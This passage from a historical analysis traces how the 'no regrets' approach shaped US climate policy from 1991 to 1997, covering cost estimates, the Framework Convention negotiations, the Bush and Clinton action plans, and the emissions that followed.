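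Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds made a related case in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (*Nature*, 1996). The IPCC had drawn up illustrative paths for stabilizing carbon dioxide at concentrations from 350 to 750 parts per million. Wigley and his colleagues drew alternative paths to the same concentrations, with emissions staying close to a business-as-usual projection at first and falling more steeply later. They expected the later cuts to be cheaper because equipment would have worn out, technology would have improved, and money not spent now could earn a return. They warned that this did not support doing nothing or waiting to see, because all their paths eventually departed from business as usual and cleaner technology had to be developed well in advance.

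George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader and Bush's chief critic in Congress on the issue, took the opposite view of delay. The week of the Chantilly meeting, the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted him as saying that delay "reduces our options and increases the final cost of action". Much of this disagreement depends on what gets built during the wait, because power stations last for decades. A government that waits for old coal plants to retire saves money if it replaces them with something cleaner, but if utilities build new coal plants in the meantime, those plants will also be subject to the later cuts. Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade developed this point in *Nature* in 1997. In their model, a fast change costs more than a slow one, so uncertainty about the eventual limit is a reason to start earlier.

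Some participants at the Harvard meeting also saw a political risk in doing nothing. They warned that if the government failed to act, a few more hot summers would probably lead to hurried regulation that froze existing technology in place, the outcome the administration least wanted.

A short delay was therefore probably cheap, provided that somebody used the time to prepare and a later government made the steeper cuts. Economists could assume those cuts in a model, but the administration's argument included nothing to bring them about.

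### What binding cuts would cost

Cost mattered most to the officials who set the policy. Hecht and Tirpak name Sununu, Richard Darman of the budget office, and Michael Boskin, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, as the most influential. In 1990 Boskin's council estimated that moving to less polluting energy would cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100, depending on how quickly cheaper substitutes and better efficiency arrived. *Greenbacks for the Greenhouse?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, traces that range to Alan Manne of Stanford University and Richard Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body. The article describes it as the global cost of a 20 per cent cut in emissions, but *CO2 Emission Limits*, the paper in which Manne and Richels published the estimate, covered only the United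 States. The Congressional Budget Office expected a gradually rising carbon tax to cost 1 to 2 per cent of national output.

To show the Harvard participants how large percentages like these were, the economist Thomas Schelling compared them with the Marshall Plan, the aid programme that helped to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. He told them that it had cost America about 1.5 per cent of its output for a couple of years. Apart from that and early American spending on NATO, no country had ever made an international contribution on such a scale. Analysts were asking for something similar every year for decades, only to keep emissions from rising.

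Engineers estimated much lower costs. In the same month as the Chantilly meeting, the Congressional Office of Technology Assessment reported that the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 29 to 33 per cent within 25 years at minimal cost. EPRI itself thought that Americans could save 24 per cent of their electricity with measures costing less than 4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The most influential estimate, that the United States could cut or offset 10 to 40 per cent of its 1990 emissions at low cost or some net saving, came from the panel behind the National Academy of Sciences' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1991). The panel listed options, estimated how many tons of emissions each could avoid in a year and what each ton would cost after subtracting the value of the energy saved, and ranked them from cheapest to dearest. The academies restated the results two years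 later in a white paper addressed to the question of American leadership, the National Academy of Sciences' *Climate Change Policy* (1993):

| Option | Net cost per ton of carbon dioxide or its equivalent | Largest possible cut, as a share of US emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in homes and commercial buildings | −$62 | 11% |
| More efficient vehicles, with no change in their size | −$40 | 4% |
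| Efficient use of electricity in industry | −$25 | 7% |
| Better management of transport systems | −$22 | 1% |
| More efficient power plants | $0 | 1% |
| Collecting gas from landfills | $1 | 3% |
| Replacing CFCs and related chemicals | $1 | 18% |
| Changes in farming | $3 | 3% |
| Replanting forests | $7 | 3% |
| Cleaner electricity supply | $45 | 13% |

A negative cost is a saving. The first five options at least pay for themselves and could together cut emissions by 24 per cent. Multiplying the panel's tonnages by its savings suggests that full use of the first four would have saved Americans about $81 billion a year. Nobody expected full use, and the headline figure of 10 to 40 per cent allows for different degrees of use.

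Economists objected that if families and firms could save $81 billion a year, they would already be doing it, so the engineers must have overlooked some costs, such as the time it takes to find and install new equipment. The panel answered that specific obstacles stood in the way. Many homeowners did not know how much an efficient furnace would save, and most state commissions did not let power companies earn a return on helping customers use less electricity. When one participant at Harvard described cheap conservation as free insurance, another replied that the cost of such measures was evidently political rather than economic.

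Each side's conclusion partly reflected its method. Models like the one Manne and Richels used assume that the economy already spends its money sensibly, apart from a few adjustments, so any limit on emissions must cost something. Lists of technologies like the panel's compare prices but leave out much of what makes people slow to change. According to *Economics of Climate Change* (1997), the assumptions behind an estimate largely determine the size of the effect on national income, and even whether it is a gain or a loss. The Reason Foundation, which favoured a no-regrets approach, reported estimates ranging from a net benefit to a loss of 1.6 per cent of output.

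So the cost of cutting emissions was about as uncertain as the warming. Boskin's highest figure was four and a half times his lowest, while the IPCC's highest figure for the warming was three times its lowest. The administration treated both uncertainties as reasons to hold back. Hecht and Tirpak, who worked on the policy at the EPA, call the disagreement about costs a compelling reason to resist targets. They are partly right, because a government that does not know what a 20 per cent cut will cost takes a risk when it promises one by treaty.

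Schelling offered a way around the problem in the same speech. He argued that the United States could not commit itself to an amount of carbon dioxide, because nobody knew what it would take to reach it. But it could commit itself to taxes, regulations and investments. Other countries would then judge it mainly by whether it had done what it promised, and only secondarily by whether emissions had fallen as expected. This is probably the best argument made against targets in 1991. But it supports a binding promise to adopt policies, which the administration was not offering either.

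### What the free measures protected against

The last premise is that measures worth taking anyway would also provide a useful amount of protection. In a June 1992 statement printed in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992), Bush claimed that his programme would cut annual emissions in 2000 by 125 to 200 million tons from the level otherwise expected. Emissions ended the decade well above their 1990 level.

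The academies' table shows that the free measures could do a great deal, but much depended on how the government went about them, because a measure can be worth its cost and still not be carried out. The panel wanted nationwide building codes, tighter appliance standards, a mixture of regulation and tax incentives for cars, and new rules for utilities. Those are the obvious remedies if homeowners lack information and utilities have the wrong incentives. A policy that relied on voluntary action would leave most of these obstacles in place and achieve only part of the saving. Some at the Harvard meeting feared that the administration would refuse to regulate "even when it is efficient and not opposed by industry", and gave appliance standards as an example of regulation that worked.

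The academies also disagreed with the administration about how far to go. They agreed that Americans could probably adapt to the likely changes, but they recommended spending on cuts as protection against "dramatic surprises" and concluded that "insurance is cheap". In the table, the measures just beyond the free ones are collecting landfill gas, replacing CFCs and related chemicals, changing farming practices and replanting forests. Together they account for 27 per cent of emissions, and the panel's figures imply a total cost of about $3.6 billion a year. Schelling gave a similar price for trees, citing a Forest Service calculation that the country could absorb 500 million tons of carbon a year for $8 or $9 billion, or between $4 and $5 per ton of carbon dioxide. The Forest Service's quantity is about nine times what the panel thought forests could offset, and the panel warned that the amount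 of suitable land was controversial.

In *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (1992), Manne and Richels compared climate research, the development of cleaner technology, and immediate emissions cuts as ways for a government to protect against warming. The more successful the research and development are, the fewer early cuts the government needs to make. That gave the administration a respectable reason to put research ahead of cuts.

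The no-regrets argument was also inconsistent with the administration's research spending. Most of the billion dollars a year that Sununu was proud of would have been wasted if warming had been certain to be harmless. Research on that scale is insurance against a danger that might be real, and it fails the no-regrets test unless side benefits such as better weather forecasts cover its full cost. Few people objected to it for that reason. The administration was evidently willing to pay something for protection against climate change, so it needed a further argument for paying for research and nothing else.

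### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show what the no-regrets test leaves out. Suppose a government can choose among four measures that each cost 100 but differ in their non-climate benefits and their expected climate benefits.

| Measure | Cost | Other benefits | Expected climate benefit | Net gain, counting climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 120 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
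| C | 100 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 100 | 20 | 40 | −40 |

A government that adopts only no-regrets measures takes A and B, whose non-climate benefits cover their cost. A government that also counts the expected climate benefit takes C as well and gains another 30. Both reject D, so counting climate benefits does not mean accepting every measure an environmentalist might propose. *Economics of Climate Change* makes the general point that a wider range of policies is economically warranted once the benefits of protecting the climate are counted.

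C is as good a measure as A. The ceiling rule rejects it because of where its benefits come from.

Now suppose that C prevents 120 of damage if warming proves dangerous and none if it proves harmless, and let p be the probability that it proves dangerous. The expected climate benefit is then 120p, and C is worth taking when

70 + 120p ≥ 100

which means when p is at least 0.25. The table's figure of 60 corresponds to p = 0.5. If scientists raised their estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, a government using expected benefits would change its mind about C. A government using the ceiling rule would reject C at 0.1, at 0.4 and at 0.9, and could spend a billion dollars a year measuring p without using the answer until somebody declared the matter proven.

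The example also shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose research will reveal in ten years, with certainty, whether warming is dangerous. A government can take C now, or wait and take it only if warming proves dangerous. Waiting avoids paying for C needlessly, but C prevents less damage if it is delayed. Let f be the fraction of the climate benefit that survives the delay, and ignore discounting and the other benefits lost during the ten years. Taking C now has an expected gain of 120p − 30, and waiting has an expected gain of p(120f − 30). At p = 0.5 the first is 30 and the second is 60f − 15, so waiting is better only if f is more than 0.75, meaning the delay loses less than a quarter of the climate benefit. That threshold rises to about 58% at p = 0.3 and falls toward zero as p approaches 1.

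Waiting can therefore be the right choice for C, but only if both of the administration's premises hold, that research will produce useful results and that delay will do little harm. A government that waits for these reasons also has to take C if the research brings bad news.

### No binding targets, or nothing beyond no-regrets?

If all five premises are true, a government has good reason not to sign a treaty that requires large emissions cuts by a fixed date, but much less reason to refuse every measure with a net cost. The administration openly concluded that it should not sign such a treaty, and in practice it came close to refusing every measure with a net cost.

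William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who was also at the MIT meeting, showed how much the two conclusions differ. In *An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases* (1992), published in *Science*, he joined a model of economic growth to a simple climate model, so that emissions caused warming and warming reduced output. He compared five policies, including doing nothing, stabilising emissions, and the path that left people best off over time. Stabilising emissions did worse than doing nothing. The best path was a tax of about $5 per ton of carbon in the 1990s, rising to around $20 by the end of the twenty-first century, which would cut emissions to roughly a tenth below business as usual.

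Opponents of targets had good reason to cite Nordhaus, and they could also use his numbers to argue that stopping at no-regrets measures did little harm at first. His initial tax works out to about $1.40 per ton of carbon dioxide. At the costs in the academies' table, that would justify collecting landfill gas and replacing CFCs, which was already under way, but not farming changes at $3 a ton or forests at $7. On these figures, a government that had actually taken every no-regrets measure in 1991 would have been very close to the best policy.

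That is a better defence of the ceiling than any the administration gave, but it depends on Nordhaus's estimate of damage, which made little allowance for the abrupt or catastrophic changes that worried Schneider, and on the weight he gave to people living a century later. Once the tax reaches $20, it would also cover the farming measures. The defence also assumes that the government takes every free measure, including those that need regulation.

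The larger difference is that later governments could adjust a carbon tax as they learned more, whereas a list of measures chosen for other reasons would give them nothing to adjust. A participant at the Harvard meeting proposed a small tax in the industrial countries that could rise as understanding of the problem changed. But the Belfer Center record suggests that Washington was not yet choosing between a tax and tradable permits. According to one speaker, officials there were still arguing over whether the United States should devote any new resources to climate change at all.

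## 1991–2000: The climate treaty, two national plans and what emissions did

American negotiators took three principles into the climate treaty talks: governments should adopt no-regrets measures, count all greenhouse gases together, and keep any targets non-binding. The talks opened at Chantilly in February 1991 and moved between Geneva, Nairobi and New York until May 1992. The United Nations wanted a treaty that heads of government could sign at its Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

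### What European governments wanted

The United States wanted a treaty like the Vienna Convention, with general aims and no numbers. European governments wanted one like the Montreal Protocol, with specific cuts in carbon dioxide by specific dates. By the second session, in June 1991, several had announced national goals, which Hecht and Tirpak list. Germany intended to emit 25 to 30 per cent less carbon dioxide in 2005 than in 1987. Britain would return to its 1990 level by 2005, and France would hold its emissions at 2 tons per person.

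Some of these goals were easier to meet than they looked. Germany expected unification with the East to help it cut emissions, and France's goal allowed its total emissions to grow with its population. In December 1991 the European Community also announced a tax on carbon and energy, which its members had not adopted when Hecht and Tirpak published their history in 1995.

Hecht and Tirpak, who were EPA officials and not neutral observers, attribute the Europeans' enthusiasm partly to politics. Ministers wanted to lead by challenging the Americans, and environment ministers hoped that a target would force their own trade and finance ministries to act. Hecht and Tirpak also point to a difference in method. European analysts mostly used simple models that found large savings from efficient technology, and few had run the whole-economy models that alarmed the White House.

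The United States offered to write a national plan within a year of signing instead of accepting a target. This fit a Japanese proposal called "pledge and review", under which each country would state what it planned to do and others would check its progress. Environmental groups called it "hedge and retreat". Schelling had argued that a country could sensibly commit to policies even if it could not commit to a quantity of emissions. The American offer was weaker than a commitment to policies, because a government would have to describe its policies but could drop them later.

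### The quarrel over CFCs

In 1990 Gray and Richard Stewart, an assistant attorney general, gave a seminar on the comprehensive approach at an IPCC meeting in Washington. The European Community objected that the approach let a country take credit for phasing out CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol already required.

The credit for phasing out CFCs would have been large. By the White House's figures, CFCs made up a quarter of the 1990 total. If they had disappeared by 2000 while the other gases grew by 14.3 per cent, the increase that the EPA later recorded, the new total would have been 0.75 × 1.143, or about 86 per cent of the old one. The United States could then have reported a 14 per cent cut despite the growth in its other emissions.

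Michael Heseltine, the British environment secretary, took a compromise to Washington in June 1991, but the administration refused it. The Community would have accepted the comprehensive approach without CFCs if the United States had accepted phased-in targets.

That October, scientists working for the United Nations Environment Programme weakened the case for counting CFCs at all. CFCs trap heat, but they also cool the climate by destroying ozone, another greenhouse gas. Justus and Morrissey (1993) explain in *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for Congress, that the cooling appeared to be about as large as the warming. Phasing out CFCs would still protect the ozone layer but might do little for the climate, so governments could no longer safely claim that the phase-out made up for rising carbon dioxide.

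The United States eventually dropped CFCs from its proposal, and the treaty's emissions provisions leave out gases that the Montreal Protocol controls. The rest of the comprehensive approach survived. Bush (1992) told the Senate that the treaty covered "all greenhouse gases", along with their sources and sinks. Methane and nitrous oxide provided about a third of the expected cuts in the national plan that followed, so the approach was useful even without CFCs.

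### How the word "aim" got into the treaty

In April 1992 the administration released *U.S. Views on Climate Change*, in which analysts from the EPA and the Department of Energy recalculated what existing programmes would achieve. They estimated cuts of 125 to 200 million tons a year, the figures Bush cited in June, which would leave emissions in 2000 between 1.5 and 6 per cent above their 1990 level. Environmentalists and other governments assumed that the United States could now accept a target, but senior White House officials still refused. They thought population, fuel prices and economic growth could push emissions towards the top of the range, and that a binding promise might then force the government into policies whose costs it could not foresee.

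The gap was small. By the National Academy of Sciences panel's figures, changes in farming and replanted forests could have closed a gap of 6 per cent for roughly $2 billion a year. The cost would probably have been higher, because the panel's quantities were maximums and the government's forecast already included some tree planting. But by the administration's own figures, the target required only modest insurance beyond the no-regrets measures. The larger risk was an error in the forecast, which turned out to be very wrong.

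Bush had some leverage because he would not promise to attend the Earth Summit until he had a treaty he could accept. British officials thought a treaty without the United States would be a serious loss. Michael Howard, Heseltine's successor, went to Washington in April, and British negotiators drafted a compromise at the State Department. Bush telephoned other leaders to recommend it. Canada, Australia and France supported it as the best they could get, and many other European governments accepted it reluctantly. The negotiating committee adopted the treaty on 9 May.

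The British text, which became Article 4.2, splits the date and the level of the European target between two paragraphs. In paragraph (a), developed countries promise to adopt policies that limit their emissions, "recognizing" that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. In paragraph (b), they promise to report on those policies "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels", but the paragraph sets no date. The word "shall" applies only to adopting policies and reporting on them, so no country has to reach a particular level of emissions.

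Both sides understood this at the time. On 8 May Clayton Yeutter, Bush's counsellor for domestic policy, wrote to John Dingell, chairman of the House energy committee, that the word "aim" was "carefully chosen" and was not a commitment, "binding or otherwise". Environmental groups complained that the text did not even guarantee stable emissions. Jean Ripert, the French chairman of the talks, told reporters that no government could guarantee its level of emissions. Even so, people soon read the two paragraphs together and judged the United States against "1990 levels by 2000".

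### What the Senate agreed to

The Senate approved the climate treaty on 7 October 1992 by a division vote, in which senators stand and an official counts them. According to the Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), Wendell Ford of Kentucky requested the division, and the presiding officer announced that two-thirds of those present had voted in favour. Justus and Morrissey also describe a division vote with a two-thirds majority. Later accounts often call the vote unanimous, which may be true, but it cannot be confirmed from the Record because no names or totals were printed.

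The speeches are more informative than the vote, because senators supported the treaty for opposite reasons. Claiborne Pell, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called it "only a first step" and wanted governments to begin negotiating targets immediately. Joseph Biden regretted that it required "only good intentions" but thought governments could build on it. Larry Craig, an Idaho Republican, thought it went "quite far enough" and that the Senate should discuss further burdens only when there were sound scientific reasons, "if ever". Pell and Biden held the floor reading, and Craig came close to the ceiling reading.

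Pell also noticed that the April forecast contradicted the administration's earlier claim that no programme beyond its national energy strategy could reduce emissions without extra cost. Its analysts had now found more such programmes, and Pell concluded that there might be others still. When a government adopts only no-regrets measures, what it achieves depends heavily on how hard its officials look for them, and the Bush administration had good reason not to look very hard.

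Mitch McConnell of Kentucky had worried that a later president might reinterpret "aim" as a binding commitment. Pell assured him that any such interpretation would have to come back to the Senate, and the committee put this in its report. The assurance protected coal states like McConnell's from a binding target but left a president free to set a domestic goal.

Bush (1992) noted in his *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* on 13 October that the United States was the first industrialised nation, and the fourth nation overall, to ratify the treaty.

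### The Energy Policy Act and Green Lights

Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in the same month. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 had made oil supplies an urgent concern, and legislators wrote most of the act to deal with energy, but it became the main legal basis for American climate policy. *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy*, a history by two analysts at the Congressional Research Service (Parker and Blodgett 2008), reports that the administration described 11 of the act's titles as "extremely important" to cutting greenhouse gases. The act included efficiency standards, research on energy technology, and help for exporters of cleaner equipment.

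One title dealt with climate change. Congress told the Energy Department to prepare a least-cost energy strategy aimed at stabilising and eventually reducing greenhouse gases, to compare possible policies, and to keep an inventory of emissions. It also set up a register in which companies could report reductions voluntarily. But it gave the department no new power to collect data for the inventory and required no overall cut in emissions.

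A stronger House bill, the Global Climate Protection Act, would have required carbon dioxide emissions to return to their 1990 level by 2000. The League of Conservation Voters (1992), which lobbied for the bill, counted 146 sponsors, about a third of the House, but Congress did not pass it.

The EPA had meanwhile started several voluntary programmes, the best known being Green Lights, which began in 1991. Companies that joined agreed to survey their lighting and replace it where the new equipment would pay for itself, and the EPA gave them technical advice and public recognition. Each firm was applying a no-regrets test to its own accounts. This was stricter than the test for society as a whole, because a company would not count the benefit of cleaner air to its neighbours.

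Green Lights had the advantage of needing no new law. When critics questioned the legal basis for such programmes, the EPA cited three existing acts on air pollution, pollution prevention and climate.

### The December 1992 plan

The administration published its *National Action Plan for Global Climate Change* in December, a month after Bush lost the election to Bill Clinton. Officials wrote that the plan "does not seek to identify or recommend additional policies". It inventoried American emissions and listed activities that already affected them. On this evidence, the Bush administration was still treating "no regrets" as a ceiling when its term ended, adopting nothing it did not want for other reasons.

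Officials forecast that with these measures emissions would be 1.4 to 6 per cent higher in 2000 than in 1990, compared with 13 per cent under a business-as-usual projection. Parker and Blodgett list the main items in millions of metric tons of carbon or its equivalent in other gases, the unit used for all quantities below.

| Measure | Expected cut in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Efficiency in commerce and industry, including Green Lights and standards | 17.0–50.1 |
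| Landfill standards | 39 |
| Green buildings and standards | 8.8 |
| Efficient motors and standards | 8.3 |
| Less nitrous oxide from nylon manufacture | 8–12 |
| Livestock waste | 7 |
| Efficient computers | 5.5 |
| Tree planting and other forestry | 5–9 |

The government could forecast savings from compulsory measures with more confidence than savings from voluntary ones. Landfill standards, which were compulsory, were the largest item with a definite figure. For the voluntary efficiency programmes in commerce and industry, the high estimate was three times the low one, probably because nobody knew how many companies would take part. This range accounts for four-fifths of the difference between the low and high totals.

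Justus and Morrissey report that critics also faulted the measures the United States had offered at the New York session that February. The critics said the country would have taken these measures anyway, and that existing law already required some of them. Such measures belong in the business-as-usual projection, and counting them as cuts makes the plan look stronger than it is.

### Clinton's goal and the energy tax

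Clinton took office in January 1993 and soon proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, called the BTU tax after the British thermal unit. Its main purpose was to reduce the federal deficit, but it was also meant to be the centrepiece of his climate policy. Because it was based on heat instead of carbon, it gave companies less reason to switch from coal to gas than a carbon tax would have. But it would have given everyone a reason to use less energy, including those outside voluntary programmes such as Green Lights.

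In an Earth Day speech on 21 April, Clinton committed the country to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. Justus and Morrissey describe this as a reversal of Bush's refusal to accept targets. The commitment was a domestic goal and did not change the treaty. The Global Climate Coalition, a group of companies that produced or used coal and oil, said it would oppose any attempt to write targets into law.

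The House narrowly passed the energy tax in May, but it failed in the Senate, and Congress settled for a small increase in fuel taxes. This left Clinton without his strongest means of reaching his goal. Government departments examined more than 200 options. Officials wanted measures that were easy to carry out and cost society and the Treasury little. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Unveils First Phase of Fast Action Global Warming Plan*, officials avoided new energy taxes and car-efficiency standards because they did not want to provoke Congress again.

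Clinton released the Climate Change Action Plan on 19 October 1993. Officials expected its nearly 50 measures, most of them voluntary, to cut emissions by 109 million tons in 2000. The government would spend $1.9 billion by the end of the decade, mostly by redirecting existing funds, and ask industry for more than $60 billion. The plan enlarged Green Lights and added programmes for efficient motors, appliances and fertiliser use. One proposal would have discouraged driving to work by requiring employers who gave workers free parking to offer them cash instead. In *Remarks at the White House Conference on Climate Change*, Clinton (1993) called the plan a first step and promised "constant monitoring" and adjustments if the measures fell short.

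Parker and Blodgett call this approach "Industrial Strength 'No Regrets'". The label fits the measures, which resembled Bush's and in many cases extended them, better than it fits the goal. Bush's officials had added up the effects of measures they already had, whereas Clinton's started with a level of emissions and looked for measures that would reach it. The goal was based on fear of climate change, but the measures had to pay for themselves or nearly so, and most had to avoid a vote in Congress, so there was no guarantee that enough of them existed to reach the goal.

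### What emissions did

US emissions in 2000 were 14.3 per cent above the 1990 level, according to Parker and Blodgett, who cite the EPA's official inventory.

| Forecast for 2000 | Change from 1990 |
|---|---|
| Bush plan, business as usual (1992) | +13% |
| Bush plan, with its measures (1992) | +1.4% to +6% |
| Clinton plan, with its measures (1993) | 0% |
| Clinton administration's revised forecast (1997) | +13% |
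| Actual emissions | +14.3% |

Emissions in 2000 were higher than the Bush administration had forecast without any new policy. It is much more likely that officials underestimated how fast emissions would grow without the measures than that the measures achieved nothing. Even in 1997, officials slightly underestimated the rise to 2000.

The State Department's *Climate Action Report* conceded in July 1997 that the country would miss the goal. It said that voluntary programmes had shown that "substantial reductions are achievable at economic savings or low costs", but that cheap energy, fast economic growth and rising demand for electricity had overshadowed this success. Even "the most draconian measures", it said, would probably not bring emissions back to the 1990 level by 2000. That assessment was reasonable with under three years left, but Clinton had set the goal almost seven years before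 the deadline.

Few other developed countries were on course to meet the treaty's aim either. A senator's statement in the Congressional Record (1997) gave one example of a country that was, Russia, whose economy had collapsed. The American failure therefore also suggests a weakness in the treaty, which asked governments only to aim for a level of emissions.

### Growth, cheap fuel or weak measures?

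Officials published enough figures to estimate roughly how much of the shortfall came from higher projected emissions and how much from smaller expected cuts. The 1993 plan was supposed to offset all growth in emissions with cuts of 109 million tons, so officials must have expected about that much growth without it. By 1997 they had raised the business-as-usual projection for 2000 by 157 million tons and lowered the expected cuts by 33 million, to 76 million. These changes add up to 190 million tons, close to the 188 million by which officials then expected to miss the goal.

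The higher projection accounts for about five-sixths of the miss, and the weaker programmes for the other sixth. If every programme had delivered what officials promised in 1993, emissions would still have been heading for about 11 per cent above their 1990 level. If the economy and fuel prices had followed the 1993 forecast, emissions would have missed the target by only about 2 per cent, even with the weaker programmes.

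In 1992 Trent Lott, a Mississippi Republican, told the Senate that if the economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be 20 per cent larger in 2000, while emissions under Bush's programme would rise by 6 per cent at most. Emissions per dollar of output would then fall by 12 to 15 per cent. In fact they fell slightly more, by about 17 per cent, but the economy grew by nearly 40 per cent, so total emissions rose by more than Lott had predicted.

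The improvement is weak evidence that the programmes worked, though, because emissions per dollar tend to fall without any climate policy. In 2002 George W. Bush promised to cut emissions per dollar by 18 per cent over ten years, but Parker and Blodgett note that officials expected three-quarters of that cut under business as usual.

The division into five-sixths and one-sixth also makes the measures look better than it should. Cheap fuel raises emissions directly, because people burn more of it, and it also makes efficiency less profitable. Suppose that new insulation costs $100 and is expected to save $120 in fuel. If fuel turns out 20 per cent cheaper, the saving falls to $96, and the insulation no longer passes the no-regrets test. Fewer measures therefore pass when fuel is cheap, which is also when people have the least reason to save energy on their own. An energy tax would have counteracted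 the fall in price.

The programmes fell short partly because Congress did not provide all the money Clinton requested. But the plan's reliance on annual funding was also a weakness, because legislators who disliked the programmes could shrink them without voting against the climate goal. By contrast, a tax or an efficiency standard stays in force until somebody repeals it.

The plan's defenders can fairly say that nobody in 1993 predicted the boom, and that the White House officials who refused a binding target in 1992 had correctly warned that growth and fuel prices could make the forecast wrong. Critics can reasonably reply that a government serious about a fixed level of emissions needs measures it can strengthen when growth is faster than expected. By 1997 the plan needed to cut 266 million tons to meet its goal, but officials expected it to cut only 76 million.

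### What the voluntary programmes achieved

Even 76 million tons was an estimate, because nobody can observe what companies would have done without the programmes. Firms already planning to save energy had the most reason to join Green Lights, so adding up members' reported savings usually exaggerates the programme's effect. A fairer method compares members with similar firms that did not join.

The State Department claimed the programmes had shown that large, cheap reductions were achievable. That claim needs the same test, and so do the 1993 plan's agreements with electric utilities. The test matters most for the utility agreements, because power stations were among the country's biggest sources of carbon dioxide.

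Companies may have joined partly because of the threat of regulation. Daniel Waters, who ran the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, told the Los Angeles Times in 1993 that if utilities did nothing voluntarily, "in a couple years, we are going to get something under a control". If many managers thought as he did, the programmes depended on a credible threat of regulation and would have become less effective as that threat faded.

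Clinton's promise to adjust the plan did not create that prospect. Officials had promised to review the programmes every two years and to consider further measures for cars by the end of 1994, but they had not said what they would do if the forecasts went wrong. When they did, nothing required the administration to adopt a tax or a tighter standard. It kept the existing programmes, added some voluntary ones, and turned most of its attention to the years after 2000, which governments were due to discuss at Kyoto in December 1997.

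## 1991–1997: How opponents of emissions limits used the phrase

While officials built national plans from no-regrets measures, critics of emissions limits outside the government used the same idea to argue against doing more. Some offered a modest programme of efficiency and research in place of limits. Some used the definition as a test and rejected every measure with a net cost. Others argued that a government would regret least if it did nothing, or if it repealed existing subsidies and regulations. An author could hold more than one of these positions, and not everyone who held them used the words "no regrets".

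### Roger Revelle and the Cosmos article

In April 1991 the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington, published "What To Do About Greenhouse Warming: Look Before You Leap" in its journal. The first author, Fred Singer, was an atmospheric physicist who became one of the best-known opponents of climate treaties. His coauthors were Chauncey Starr, who had founded EPRI, and Roger Revelle, an oceanographer who had helped show in the 1950s that the sea would not quickly absorb all the carbon dioxide that people emit.

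They concluded that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". They saw little risk in delay, because they expected scientists to understand the problem much better within a decade. They also thought many kinds of energy conservation made economic sense whether or not the planet warmed. Their position combined the wait-and-see argument with a short no-regrets programme, much as the administration had done that February. But the conclusion ruled out only drastic action, so a government could accept it and still replant forests at $7 per ton of carbon dioxide, which has a net cost but is hardly drastic.

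Revelle died in July 1991. The article became a political issue a year later because he had taught Al Gore at Harvard. In *The New Republic* of 6 July 1992, three days before Clinton chose Gore as his running mate, the journalist Gregg Easterbrook complained that Gore's book *Earth in the Balance* did not mention Revelle's last paper. Two of Revelle's colleagues, Munk and Frieman, objected in *Let Roger Revelle Speak for Himself* (1992). They quoted Easterbrook's further claim that Revelle had come to believe carbon emissions "should be restricted, but are far less hazardous than initially feared", so even Easterbrook described Revelle as favoring restrictions.

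Revelle's daughter, Carolyn Revelle Hufbauer, wrote in the *Washington Post* that September that by "drastic" he had meant measures costing trillions of dollars, and that he had continued to recommend taking prudent steps immediately. Justin Lancaster, who had worked with Revelle, accused Singer of pressing Revelle to lend his name to the article while he was sick. Singer denied it and sued for libel. Lancaster retracted the accusation in a 1994 settlement and later withdrew the retraction, so people still dispute how far the article represented Revelle's views. Hufbauer's account fits the article's wording and is close to the floor reading. Opponents of limits cited the same sentence to support the ceiling reading, and Revelle's name gave it more weight than Singer's alone would have.

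### A modest programme in place of limits

After Clinton set his goal for 2000, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group in California, proposed two alternatives. Under its "no-regrets" strategy, the government would improve energy efficiency and reduce air pollutants that it had already identified as harmful. Any fall in greenhouse gases would be a side-effect. The "no-regrets-plus" strategy added more investment in energy research, demonstration and development, to give the country more flexibility if warming proved serious. The foundation generally preferred competitive markets in research to government programmes that try to pick winners.

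The "plus" fits the definition no better than the Bush administration's spending on climate research did. Unless the extra research pays for itself, it is insurance against climate change, and the same reasoning would also support cheap emissions cuts. A defender could fairly answer that research is easier to stop than regulation if the danger fades, but that is equally an argument against regulations the foundation might have liked.

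The foundation did not openly reject the science. It reported that estimates of how higher temperatures would affect American farming ranged from a loss of $10 billion a year to a gain of $10 billion, and it objected that direct emissions cuts would be costly while their benefits were so uncertain.

The Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that had promised in 1993 to fight any attempt to write targets into law, supported voluntary efforts by companies. Eighteen farm and food organisations took a similar position in a November 1996 letter to Clinton, which a senator later had printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). They asked Clinton to stop supporting binding caps until scientists agreed more strongly that caps were justified. If controls proved justified, the groups wanted them to be voluntary,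 or designed to disrupt farmers as little as possible. Their preferred response might therefore still be voluntary even if scientists proved the danger, whereas people who argue for waiting usually imply that bad news would lead to stronger action.

Voluntary measures are also different from no-regrets measures, which are defined by how their costs compare with their benefits. An appliance standard can save buyers more than it costs them, even though it is mandatory for manufacturers. A company can also volunteer to spend money it will never get back. American Electric Power and British Petroleum, for example, were working with the Nature Conservancy and the Bolivian government to expand Bolivia's parks and forests, to offset some of American Electric Power's emissions from coal. That spending is closer to insurance than to an investment that pays for itself, such as a lighting upgrade. Opponents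 who treated voluntary and no-regrets measures as the same could present a refusal to regulate as a conclusion about costs.

### A test that excluded any net cost

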